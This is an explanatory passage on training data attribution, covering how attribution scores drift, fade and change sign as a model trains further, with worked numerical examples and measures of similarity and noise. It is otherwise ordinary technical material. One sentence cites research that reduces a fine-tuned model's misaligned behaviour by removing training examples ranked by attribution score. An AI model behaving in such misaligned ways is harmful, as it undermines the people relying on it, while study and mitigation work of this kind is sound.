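# How Training Data Attribution Scores Change With Further Training

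## What an attribution score measures, and what further training can do to it

Training data attribution methods estimate how individual training examples affect a machine learning model's behaviour. They give each example an attribution score, a number that estimates its effect on one of the model's outputs. *Traceprop* (2026) lists the tasks that now rely on these scores: debugging, valuing and curating data, analysing copyright and privacy, and making a model forget particular examples.

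Most attribution scores are computed from a model at one point in its training, and the model usually changes afterwards. A developer may train it for longer, fine-tune it on new data, or release it to people who fine-tune it again. The old scores then describe parameters that nobody uses any more. Whether that matters depends on what the scores were for.

Suppose a classifier has been trained on 10,000 labelled images to sort handwritten digits into ones and sevens. It gets nearly all new images right, but classifies one particular seven as a one. Which training images made that error more likely, and which made it less likely?

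The classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. Its loss on an image measures how wrong it is on that image, and is commonly the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. If it gives the troublesome test image a 20% chance of being a seven, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training lowers the loss on the training images in many small steps. Each step needs a gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training procedure, computes the gradient on one image or a small batch and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction, with the learning rate setting how far they move. An epoch is one pass through all the training images, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

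### From retraining to gradients

The direct way to find out what a training image does is to delete it, train again and compare. For training image $z_i$ and test image $z_{test}$, the leave-one-out effect is

$$L(z_{test}; \theta_{-i}) - L(z_{test}; \theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\theta_{-i}$ are the parameters that training reaches without $z_i$. If the classifier's 20% drops to 19% when one image is missing, the test loss rises by about 0.05, and that is the effect. A positive number means that the image was helpful, since the error gets worse without it; a negative number means that it was harmful. Doing this for every training image yields a list of 10,000 numbers for this one test image, its attribution vector.

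It also takes 10,001 training runs, and the scores may still be unreliable, because two runs on identical data give different results on the test image if the images are in a different random order. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) notes that the number of models needed grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. This is why there is interest in scores that need no retraining.

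The simplest is Grad-Dot, the inner product of two gradients at the same checkpoint:

$$a_i = \nabla L(z_{test}; \theta) \cdot \nabla L(z_i; \theta)$$

The score reflects how one training step on $z_i$ changes the test loss. The step moves the parameters by the learning rate times the negative of that image's gradient. This changes the test loss by roughly minus the learning rate times the score, which is the dot product of the test and training gradients. The step therefore lowers the test loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions. With a test gradient of (2, −1) and a training gradient of (1, −3), the score is 5, so a step at a learning rate of 0.01 should lower the test loss by about 0.05. The approximation is good for a single step. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient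 Descent*, compared it with the actual change in loss at each step for 100 test images and a small digit classifier, and found a correlation of 0.978.

What Grad-Dot leaves out is the rest of the training set. If the other images hold a parameter firmly in place, a push on it from one image will not last. The influence function, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into deep learning, corrects for this resistance:

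$$a_i = \nabla L(z_{test}; \theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z_i; \theta)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the effect of a push along sharply curved directions and enlarges it along flat ones. Dividing the result by the number of training examples estimates the leave-one-out effect.

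The correction can reorder the images. Suppose the test gradient is still (2, −1), and the training loss has curvature 1 along the first parameter and 10 along the second. An image with gradient (1, −3) scores higher on Grad-Dot than an image with gradient (2, 0), 5 against 4. It scores lower on the influence function, 2.3 against 4, because most of its gradient lies along the second parameter, which the other images constrain more tightly. Koh and Liang saw a more striking case with a real classifier of 1s and 7s. When they dropped the Hessian, every training 7 came out as helpful to a test 7 and every training 1 as harmful. With the Hessian restored, many of the harmful images were oddly drawn 7s that made the model less likely to classify the test image as a 7.

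(Koh and Liang's own formula carries a minus sign. They measured the effect of giving an example more weight rather than of removing it, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check this first.)

These formulas estimate the leave-one-out effect very well for simple models, but much worse for neural networks. Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified digit and retrained a logistic regression after deleting each in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine gradient-based methods, including Grad-Dot and several versions of the influence function, in *dattri*, a software library with a benchmark. All nine predicted leave-one-out effects better than chance on logistic regression, but they rated all nine as similar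 to random on neural networks.

The influence function assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but neural networks usually stop somewhere else. The standard repair is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature so that the inverse exists and stays finite. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that such repairs move the score away from the leave-one-out effect it was supposed to estimate. The leave-one-out effect of a single example is also very sensitive to the randomness of retraining, so a low correlation with it does not by itself show that a score is meaningless. The score may still be a decent estimate of a different quantity.

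### Contribution, sensitivity and access

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) distinguish contribution from sensitivity in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*. People who ask which images caused the misread seven usually want to know about contribution, meaning what each image did to the model during training. The natural test of that is to retrain without the image. A gradient at the finished model does not capture this history, but it can indicate sensitivity, meaning how the finished model would respond if training continued with or without the image. Wei and colleagues propose further training with and without the example as the standard for judging such scores.

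A training example can have a large contribution but a sensitivity near zero. Suppose the classifier learned a lot from one clearly drawn seven in the first epoch. By the last epoch it labels that image correctly with near certainty, so the image's loss and gradient are almost zero. Grad-Dot then gives the image a score near zero for every test image. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare an estimate made from the final parameters alone to reading only the ending of a book.

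Retraining is also an imperfect measure of contribution. If the training set holds two near copies of the same seven, deleting one will probably change nothing, even though the pair may matter a good deal. Garima and colleagues make this objection to the leave-one-out approach in general.

Koh and Liang's paper shows how easily the two questions can be confused. To check their scores on a convolutional network (a neural network designed for images), they started from the finished parameters and trained for another 30,000 steps without the deleted image, rather than retraining from the beginning for each deletion. Under Wei and colleagues' distinction, this procedure tests sensitivity.

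What anyone can measure depends on what they have in hand, and Wei and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- With the training algorithm, an analyst can retrain on altered data and measure contribution directly. Usually only the developer is in this position.
- With the saved checkpoints, and details such as the learning rates, an analyst can trace an example's effects along the path that training took. This too is mostly the developer's privilege.
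- With the final model only, sensitivity is what remains. This is the position of anyone who downloads a model from a platform such as Hugging Face, and also of a developer who cannot afford to run the training again.

The final-model-only setting still assumes that the analyst has the training data, which for many released models is a large assumption.

### Three questions about further training

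The developer of the digit classifier now saves a checkpoint after epoch 10, computes the attribution vector for the misread seven, and continues training. The question of whether the scores still hold might mean three different things.

The developer could compute the scores again at a later checkpoint and compare the two vectors to measure drift, the change between them. Xing, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection*, looked for drift in a 1.1-billion-parameter language model for code. At several checkpoints, they scored training samples by taking a single training step on each sample and measuring the change in loss on a set of programming problems. What counted as a beneficial sample changed during training, then settled in the later stages.

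Alternatively, the developer could keep the old scores and test them by continuing training from epoch 10, with and without a given image, and checking whether the image's old score predicted the difference in outcome. The loss of accuracy as that training gets longer is called fading. The term comes from *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023), which argues that influence functions can predict the effect of changing the training data only for a limited number of further training steps.

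A third option is a path score, which adds up an example's effects over the whole of training instead of measuring them at a single checkpoint. The total covers training only up to a chosen endpoint, and a different endpoint might give a different ranking.

A related kind of score, defined by an endpoint of training, depends on which endpoint is chosen. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scored training texts by how far each one moved a language model towards its final parameters, at step 143,000. Replacing the final checkpoint with the one at step 140,000 hardly changed the ranking. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.997. With the checkpoint at step 30,000, it was −0.554. Some of that reversal comes from the design, because four of the five stretches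 of training sampled lay after step 30,000, when the model was already moving away from the new reference point. The score also measures distance between parameters rather than test loss.

A made-up example shows how the three answers can differ. Three training images, A, B and C, have the scores below for the misread seven, recomputed at the start of each epoch. We assume that leaving an image out of an epoch raises the test loss in proportion to its score, and that these effects add up.

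| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 11 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Epoch 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Epoch 13 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Epochs 14, 15 and 16, each | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total, epochs 11 to 13 | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Total, epochs 11 to 16 | 12 | 13 | 15 |

Between the start of epoch 11 and the start of epoch 13, the order of the images' scores reverses, which is about as much as a ranking can change. The epoch 11 scores still match the images' effects on the outcome over this period. Leaving A out of epochs 11 to 13 does the most damage, followed by B and then C, because A's early effect dominates the sum. From epoch 13 onwards the recomputed scores stop changing, but the epoch 11 scores stop matching the outcome, and by the end of epoch 16, C matters most and A least. A path score started at epoch 11 would rank A first if training ended at epoch 13, and C first if it ended at epoch 16.

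Conversely, scores can stay steady and still predict badly. Leaving an image out at one step alters every later step, so real effects do not simply add up. Schioppa and colleagues find that the usual path score omits this dependence. Suppose A has a near copy in the training set, and the scores rank the three images in the same order at every checkpoint, with A first. If the classifier trains for long enough without A, it can learn from the copy what it would have learned from A. The measured effect of removing A then shrinks towards zero, even though A still has the highest score.

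### Who needs which answer

Recomputing the scores would avoid some of these problems, but it takes a lot of compute. According to *Traceprop*, preparing to attribute a finished model's predictions takes one or two extra passes over the whole training set, which is often more work than the fine-tuning itself. So people reuse old scores or rely on a single checkpoint.

Drift matters to an auditor who examines a released model. Scores that the developer computed before the last round of fine-tuning describe the sensitivities of an earlier model, and they apply to the released model only if recomputed scores agree with them. Low drift is still not enough to establish which data caused a behaviour, because that depends on the data's contribution, and the scores measure sensitivity.

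Someone selecting training data scores candidate examples at the current checkpoint, keeps the best and trains on them for a long time. The scores have to predict effects at the end of that training, so fading can make the selection worse. Drift also matters if they plan to use the same scores for a later selection. Xing and colleagues found that their scores shifted during training and concluded that selection should be dynamic. Some evidence suggests that rough scores can still be useful. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports experiments that removed fine-tuning examples in order of attribution score to reduce a model's misaligned behaviour. Scores computed on the target model itself generally worked best, but scores from other models kept part of their predictive value. This evidence is only suggestive here because it compares different models rather than checkpoints of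 one model.

People who hunt for mislabelled examples compute each example's effect on its own loss, reasoning that a wrongly labelled image is an outlier the model can fit only by learning that specific image. Garima and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after deliberately mislabelling 10% of the training images. Their path score placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of the ranking, while the two rival methods they tested placed less than half there. Which errors ranked highly depended on the checkpoint. Scores from epoch 30 found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, and scores from epoch 150 found more of the trucks, probably because the network learned those classes at different times. A search using only one of these checkpoints would have missed errors that the other ranked near the top.

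## Measuring change with cosine similarity and rank correlation

To measure drift, the developer of the digit classifier needs a number for how similar two attribution vectors are. The vectors cover the same training images and the same test image but come from different checkpoints. Four measures are common, and they can give very different results for the same pair.

Call the old scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and the new ones $b_1, \dots, b_n$. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

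$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between two vectors of attribution scores is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores their lengths, so multiplying every score in a vector by the same positive number doesn't change it.

Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity between two score vectors after subtracting each vector's mean. It therefore stays the same if all the scores in a vector are multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by the same amount.

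Spearman correlation, the usual rank correlation, replaces each score by its rank and takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no scores are tied, this comes to

$$\rho_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the change in example $i$'s rank. Spearman ignores everything except the order. The gap between the first and second examples can grow a hundredfold without affecting it.

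Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring examples at the old checkpoint that are still among the k highest at the new one. It ignores the order within the top k and everything ranked below it. Some papers instead report Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared examples by the number of distinct examples across both lists. Two top-five lists that share four examples have an overlap of 0.8 and a Jaccard similarity of 4/6, or 0.67. Two unrelated rankings of n examples have an average overlap of k/n, so an overlap of 0.10 between two top-10% lists is no better than chance.

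### Five scores and four changes

Suppose five training images have the old scores (3, 1, 0, −1, −3) for the misread seven. The table compares them with four possible sets of new scores.

| Change | New scores | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every score | (6, 2, 0, −2, −6) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 2 to every score | (5, 3, 2, 1, −1) | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
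| Multiply the top score by ten | (30, 1, 0, −1, −3) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Reorder the small scores | (3, −0.1, 0.1, 0, −3) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

Doubling all the scores leaves every measure at 1. This is usually convenient, because the overall size of the scores often changes during training. But if someone flags every image whose score passes a fixed threshold, doubling changes which images they flag, and the measures don't reflect that change.

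Adding 2 to every score lowers only the cosine, to 20/(√20 × √40), or 0.71. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is still 1, but the fourth image has gone from harmful to helpful. Anyone deleting the harmful images would now delete one instead of two. Wei and colleagues chose cosine similarity partly because it is stricter than Pearson correlation. In some of their experiments, all the measured effects shifted up or down together by an amount that varied from epoch to epoch, and the cosine curves became very noisy.

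Adding the same constant to both sets of scores can also raise the cosine. If the old scores are reversed to give (−3, −1, 0, 1, 3) and 100 is then added to every score in both versions, Pearson and Spearman are −1, as they should be for a complete reversal. The cosine is 0.999 because the constant makes up almost all of both vectors. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a real case of an inflated cosine, although its scores are for patches of an input image rather than training examples. Explanations computed before and after randomising all of a model's parameters had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was −0.163 and their top tenths overlapped by 0.109, about the level expected by chance. The paper attributes the high cosine to the smoothness of the maps.

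In the last row of the table, the two large scores don't change, while the three small ones shrink and change order. The cosine barely changes because the large scores account for 18 of the old vector's squared length of 20. Spearman correlation gives a swap between small scores the same weight as a swap between large ones. The ranks go from (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) to (1, 4, 2, 3, 5), the squared differences add up to 6, and the correlation drops to 1 − 36/120, or 0.70.

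With more examples, the two measures can disagree almost completely. In a set of 1,000 training images, suppose five score 10, five score −10 and the other 990 have random scores of around 0.1 in size. At the next checkpoint, the ten large scores are unchanged and the 990 small ones are redrawn at random. The cosine similarity is 0.99 and the Spearman correlation is about 0.03. Someone looking for the images that caused an error would get the same answer at both checkpoints, but someone keeping the better-scoring half of the data would find that about half of the chosen images had changed, as they would after a random draw.

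When Wei and colleagues measured the effects of 50 training sentences on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, almost all the effects were close to zero, with one or two sizeable ones at either end of the range. A low Spearman correlation between two attribution vectors like this may only reflect changes in rank among examples that have almost no effect.

A high cosine similarity does not guarantee that the top-ranked items stay the same. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared vectors of 75 feature weights fitted on different samples of 2,000 prompts. These weights are not scores for training examples. The cosine similarities were all close to 0.8, but the top-five lists shared only two to four features (a Jaccard similarity of 0.25 to 0.67).

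It therefore helps to report both cosine similarity and a rank correlation, along with the top-k overlap at the k the user will act on. If cosine is high and Spearman is low, the small scores have probably been reshuffled, or both vectors contain a common constant, which Pearson correlation would reveal. Low cosine with high Spearman suggests that the scores have shifted by a constant or that a few have changed greatly in size.

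### From two checkpoints to a drift curve

For a whole training run, it helps to have one drift value per epoch. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, gives a formula for this that is easy to borrow. It was designed for a different kind of attribution, which scores the words of an input sentence by their importance to a classifier's decision. Applied to training examples, it becomes

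$$D_t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[1 - s\!\left(a_j^{(t)}, a_j^{(t-1)}\right)\right]$$

where $a_j^{(t)}$ is the attribution vector for test example $j$ after epoch $t$, $m$ is the number of test examples, and $s$ is cosine similarity or one of the correlations. A value of 0 means no change that $s$ can detect, 1 means that the successive vectors are unrelated, and 2 means that they are exact opposites. The training and test examples must stay the same throughout, or differences between samples will pass for drift. Dhayalkar used a fixed set of 500 validation examples for this reason.

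Dhayalkar takes the absolute value of every score before comparing, so a word that goes from strongly supporting a decision to strongly opposing it shows no drift. This step should not be carried over to training examples, because it would erase the difference between helpful and harmful ones.

Dhayalkar also proposes a rule for when the scores have settled: the first epoch at which drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, is no higher than the run's median drift. In experiments with two small language models and two datasets, the rule picked epoch 3 every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because five epochs yield only four drift values, and if those fall steadily, the rule always picks epoch 3. Since the threshold comes from the run's own drift values, the rule can show that drift has slowed, but not that it has become small.

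The formula compares vectors separately for each test example, then averages the results. Averaging the scores first could hide changes in which a training image becomes more helpful to one test image and less helpful to another. Pooling all the scores into one long vector would let the test images with the largest gradients dominate the cosine.

Even when the steps are done in the right order, the average can mislead. A mean drift of 0.3 could come from a drift of 0.3 on every test image, or from no drift on 70% of them and a complete loss of similarity on the rest, so the spread should be shown too. Using many test examples also may not add much evidence. In Wei and colleagues' film-review experiment, the same two training sentences had the most influence on almost every test sentence, so a stable average there would mostly reflect the stability of those two sentences' scores.

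Scoring a random sample of training examples from a larger set also introduces a small bias, because the Spearman correlation in the sample tends to be lower than the correlation in the full set, $\rho_s$. The expected difference is $3(\rho_s - \tau)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of examples in the sample and $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how many pairs of examples keep their order. For a true Spearman correlation of 0.68 and a Kendall correlation of 0.49, a typical combination, the difference is about 0.05 with ten training examples and less than 0.01 with a hundred. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that averaging over test examples reduces the random error but not this bias, and they give a correction for it.

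A more serious limitation is that the curve compares only neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose the cosine similarity between successive epochs is always 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. If the vector keeps turning in the same direction, it turns 89 degrees in eleven epochs, and its similarity to the starting vector falls to about 0.01. If each turn is in a direction unrelated to the earlier ones, the similarity after eleven epochs is 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. If the vector swings back and forth between two positions, the similarity never falls below 0.99. All three cases produce the same flat drift curve at 0.01. Spearman correlation has the same weakness because it is the cosine of the angle between two vectors of ranks.

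The remedy is to compare distant checkpoints directly, ideally every checkpoint with every other. Comparing every pair also helps separate steady drift from noise. Steady drift makes agreement fall as checkpoints get further apart, whereas if each vector is a fixed pattern plus independent noise at each checkpoint, neighbouring and distant checkpoints agree equally well. The spacing of the checkpoints also matters, because a drift of 0.01 over 100 steps is a much faster change than the same drift over 10,000 steps.

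### The noise ceiling

The randomness that makes leave-one-out effects unreliable also affects attribution scores. Two runs with different initial parameters or image orders will have different scores at epoch 10, even though both have trained for the same number of epochs. Some attribution methods add further randomness, for example by compressing gradients with random projections.

A very small change in training can greatly change an attribution score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a simple network twice on part of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and changed only the order of the first two images of one class. An image received a high score when the network saw it early and a much lower score when it came later.

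The noise ceiling is the agreement between two independent estimates at the same checkpoint. If the scores from two runs have a similarity of 0.8 at epoch 10 and again at epoch 20, we should not expect a higher similarity between epoch 10 of one run and epoch 20 of the other. A similarity of 0.75 between them would suggest very little drift.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) studied this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They used tiny training sets, 150 images of three MNIST digits and 500 images from CIFAR-10, so that they could retrain without each image in turn. They trained ten times on each version of the data and kept the checkpoints from the last five epochs, which gave them 50 models per version. For every pair of a training image and a test image, they tested whether the average leave-one-out effect was large relative to the variation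 between models, as indicated by a small p-value.

For a small convolutional network with varying initial parameters, the p-values averaged 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When the initial parameters were fixed and only the batch order varied, the average on the digits fell to 0.025, so initialisation was the larger source of noise. (For CIFAR-10 with fixed initial parameters, the paper gives 0.487 in one place and 0.623 in another.) A vision transformer, a more complex type of network, averaged 0.786 on the digits when only the batch order varied. Some pairs had a stable effect in the experiments with convolutional networks, but practically none did in those with transformers. Nguyen and colleagues advise relying on attribution only for pairs with a stable effect.

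These results show that seed noise can outweigh the effect of a single example, but they do not give a noise ceiling for drift. The 50 models include five successive checkpoints from each run, so the analysis counts any real change over the last five epochs as noise. P-values also do not measure agreement between vectors. In a well-calibrated test, pure noise gives p-values that average about 0.5, and several of the averages here are well above that, so these p-values are better suited to comparing conditions than to estimating how much of a score is noise.

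The study also shows that a stable score is not necessarily a good one. Grad-Cos, the cosine between the training gradient and the test gradient, had an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits, compared with 0.331 for the leave-one-out effect itself. Grad-Cos was far more stable than the effect it was meant to estimate, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident.

Correcting a measured similarity for noise takes a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904. Suppose that each vector consists of a true signal plus independent noise, and let its reliability $r$ be the share of its variance that is signal. The reliability is also the Pearson correlation to expect between two independent estimates of the same vector, so it can be measured by running the training twice. Noise increases the variance of each vector but leaves their covariance the same on average, which gives

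$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{r_{\text{old}} \, r_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the scores from epochs 10 and 20 correlate at 0.56, and the reliability is 0.8 at both epochs. The square root of the product of the two reliabilities is 0.8, so the true correlation is 0.56/0.8, or 0.70. The scores have drifted, but the raw correlation overstates how much.

Vary and colleagues apply the same correction to a related problem. They train models on random halves of a dataset and measure how well an attribution method predicts the resulting outputs. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the noise from retraining had 3.43 times the variance of the signal for the median test image. By Spearman's formula, a perfect prediction would correlate at only 0.48 with the output of a single retrained model, and at 0.77 with the average of five. For two language models, the ratio of noise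 to signal was much lower, at 0.19 and 0.39. The maximum correlation therefore has to be measured separately for each model and dataset.

The formula holds for Pearson correlation. Vary and colleagues convert the result to Spearman with $\rho_s = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin(\rho/2)$, which turns 0.70 into 0.68 and is exact if the two quantities are jointly normal. Across 220 settings, their results stayed within 0.006 of what normality predicts. But their quantities are predictions and outputs for random halves of the training data, where the effects of thousands of examples add up. An attribution vector with two large scores and hundreds near zero is far from normally distributed. Noise can leave its Pearson correlation almost unchanged while changing its ranks substantially, so it is safer to measure a separate ceiling for each similarity measure.

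In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) report figures that approximate such a ceiling. They scored 5,000 synthetic training tasks for a small model that makes predictions from tables of data, and repeated this across several seeds and checkpoints. The mean Spearman correlation between repetitions was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn (the path score of Garima and colleagues) and 0.78 for TRAK, which uses random projections. If the influence scores of two checkpoints of this model correlated at 0.80, most of the shortfall from 1 would be ordinary variation. But the repetitions mix checkpoints with seeds, so the 0.85 may already include some drift, and the ceiling from seeds alone could be higher. Bouadi and colleagues also warn that two methods can each give reproducible rankings and still disagree about which tasks matter.

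The two checkpoints usually come from one run, so they share their initial parameters and much of their data order, and their noise is not independent. Their scores may agree better than those of two separate runs at the same epoch. Dividing by the reliability would then overstate the true correlation, possibly pushing it above 1. A cleaner design uses two runs, A and B. The correlation between A and B at each epoch, say 10 and 20, gives the reliability for that epoch. The developer then correlates A at epoch 10 with B at epoch 20, and B at epoch 10 with A at epoch 20, and corrects the average of these two correlations.

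Whether the developer needs any correction depends on what they want to know. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish predictions about a training procedure, which gives a different model each time, from predictions about one specific model. For the specific model, they fix the initial parameters and the data order, which removes seed noise. Their predicted losses for an image classifier retrained without a random 1% of its data had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses. The same reasoning applies to drift. Computing Grad-Dot twice at one saved checkpoint gives the same vector, apart from rounding, so the ceiling is 1 and any difference between epochs 10 and 20 is a real change in that model's scores. The developer needs the second run to claim that ten more epochs would change the scores in the same way if training were repeated.

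Averaging scores over many seeds makes them more reliable, but it can hide differences between runs that matter to the developer. Panda and colleagues compare two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Their average effects are equal, but someone who trains once should remove the first, while someone who trains many times and keeps the best model should remove the second. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) score an example by how its removal changes the whole distribution of outcomes across runs. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the largest effect on that distribution changed the average prediction only modestly. It mainly made the predictions vary much more from run to run, which a comparison of averaged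 scores would largely miss.

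## Why an example's score changes as the model learns

When further training moves the parameters a short distance from a checkpoint, Grad-Dot scores change because the gradients change.

Let $g_{test}$ and $g_i$ be the gradients of the test loss and of the loss on training example $i$, and let $\delta$ be the small change in the parameters. Each example's loss has its own Hessian, which describes how its gradient changes as the parameters move. After the move, the test gradient is roughly $g_{test} + H_{test}\delta$ and the training gradient is roughly $g_i + H_i\delta$. Multiplying them and dropping the product of the two small changes gives

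$$a_i(\theta + \delta) \approx g_{test}\cdot g_i + (H_{test}\,\delta)\cdot g_i + g_{test}\cdot (H_i\,\delta)$$

The old score is $g_{test}\cdot g_i$. The correction $(H_{test}\delta)\cdot g_i$ comes from the turning of the test gradient, and the correction $g_{test}\cdot(H_i\delta)$ comes from the turning of the training gradient. ("Turning" here includes any change in length.)

When the test gradient turns, scores rise for training examples whose gradients point along $H_{test}\delta$ and fall for those whose gradients point against it. When a training example's gradient turns, only that example's score changes. Either correction can be large even when the old score is small. If a training example has a long gradient almost at right angles to the test gradient, its score is near zero, and a slight turn in either gradient can change the score's sign.

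The influence function also changes because the curvature of the average training loss shifts by some amount $\Delta H$, which adds a correction of about $-g_{test}^{\top}H^{-1}(\Delta H)H^{-1}g_i$.

### Prediction errors and similarity

To see what in the model is changing, it helps to write each gradient as a product. If the model has a single output $f(x)$ and the loss is half the squared error, $\frac{1}{2}(f(x)-y)^2$, the chain rule gives

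$$\nabla L = (f(x) - y)\,\nabla f(x)$$

The loss gradient is the prediction error, $e = f(x) - y$, times the gradient of the model's output. Grad-Dot then becomes

$$a_i = e_{test}\; e_i\; K(x_{test}, x_i), \qquad K(x_{test}, x_i) = \nabla f(x_{test})\cdot\nabla f(x_i)$$

The matrix of all these inner products $K$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or kernel for short. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny parameter update. If $K$ is large and positive for two examples, a step that raises the output on one also raises it on the other.

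The same formula holds for the digit classifier if its single output is the log-odds that an image is a seven. The error is then the predicted probability of a seven minus the label, which is 1 for a seven and 0 for a one. The misread seven has an error of 0.2 − 1, or −0.8.

The model's error on a test example multiplies every score in that example's attribution vector. As this error shrinks, it scales all the scores down in proportion without changing their pattern. The pattern changes because the errors on different training examples shrink at different rates and because the kernel changes.

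Changes in the errors can reverse a ranking even when the kernel stays the same. Suppose a neat seven in the training set has a similarity of 10 to the misread seven, and a scrawled seven has a similarity of 4. At epoch 10 their errors are −0.3 and −0.5, so their scores are 2.4 and 1.6. By epoch 20 the classifier has almost fully learned the neat seven, whose error is now −0.02, but the scrawled seven still has an error of −0.4. If the misread seven's error is now −0.7, the scores are 0.14 and 1.12, so the scrawled seven ranks first.

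*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses a similar split for models with many outputs. It splits one training step's effect on another example into three factors: the similarity between the examples, the prediction gap on the training example, and a normalization that converts changes in raw outputs into changes in log-probabilities. In experiments on handwritten digits, the similarity stayed relatively stable while the prediction gap changed. Ren also found that the model's predictions for hard examples zig-zag during training, and traced this to the changing gap.

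### Changing sign without a sudden event

A regression with one parameter shows how far the errors alone can change the scores. The model predicts $\theta x$, and the loss is half the squared error. Training points A and B have $y=1$ and $y=3$, the test point has $y=2$, and all three have $x=1$. The gradient of the output is $x$, which is 1 here, so the kernel is always 1. Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and approaches $\theta = 2$, where the average training loss is lowest.

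| θ | Error on A | Error on B | Test error | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the model's predictions are too low for all three points. A step on either training point raises θ, which lowers the test loss, so both scores are positive. Once θ passes 1, the prediction is too high for A but still too low for the test point. A step on A now lowers θ and raises the test loss, so A's score is negative. The sign changes even though θ has moved smoothly in one direction and the similarities have stayed the same. The cosine similarity between the attribution vectors at θ = 0 and θ = 1.5 is 4/(√40 × √0.625), or 0.8.

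At θ = 2 both scores are zero, so the cosine is undefined. Just before that point, the cosine similarity with the starting vector is about 0.45, and if training overshoots slightly, it jumps to about −0.45, even though the scores are tiny on both sides. Cosine similarity becomes unreliable when the test error is close to zero, and a drift curve should leave out such test examples or show them separately.

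The expansion works well here for small moves. Going from θ = 0 to 0.1 changes A's score by −0.1 through the change in the test gradient and by −0.2 through the change in the training gradient. The predicted score is therefore 1.7, and the true score is 1.71. For the full move to θ = 1.5, the expansion predicts −2.5, while the true score is −0.25. The difference of 2.25 is the product of the two gradient changes, which the expansion leaves out.

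Influence-function scores also change sign, even though they are divided by curvature. The average training loss has a curvature of 1 at every θ, so the scores are exactly the same as Grad-Dot's. Damping would only divide them by a larger positive number, without changing their signs. At the end of training, both methods also poorly predict the effect of removing a point. Retraining without A gives θ = 3, retraining without B gives θ = 1, and either raises the test loss from 0 to 0.5. Both points are therefore helpful, but their first-order scores at θ = 2 are zero.

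There is a general reason to expect mixed signs late in training. At a minimum of the average training loss, the training gradients add up to zero. The Grad-Dot scores for any test example must then add up to zero too, because their sum is the inner product of the test gradient with the sum of the training gradients. The same argument applies to the influence function. Early in training, most examples may push the model in a direction that helps the test example. If training gets close to a minimum, the helpful and harmful scores have to balance. (A penalty on large parameters, which many developers add to the loss, makes the balance inexact.)

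Language models show something similar on a large scale. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, studied models with 14 million to 472 million parameters. They measured how far changes in loss cancel across tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Their measure is

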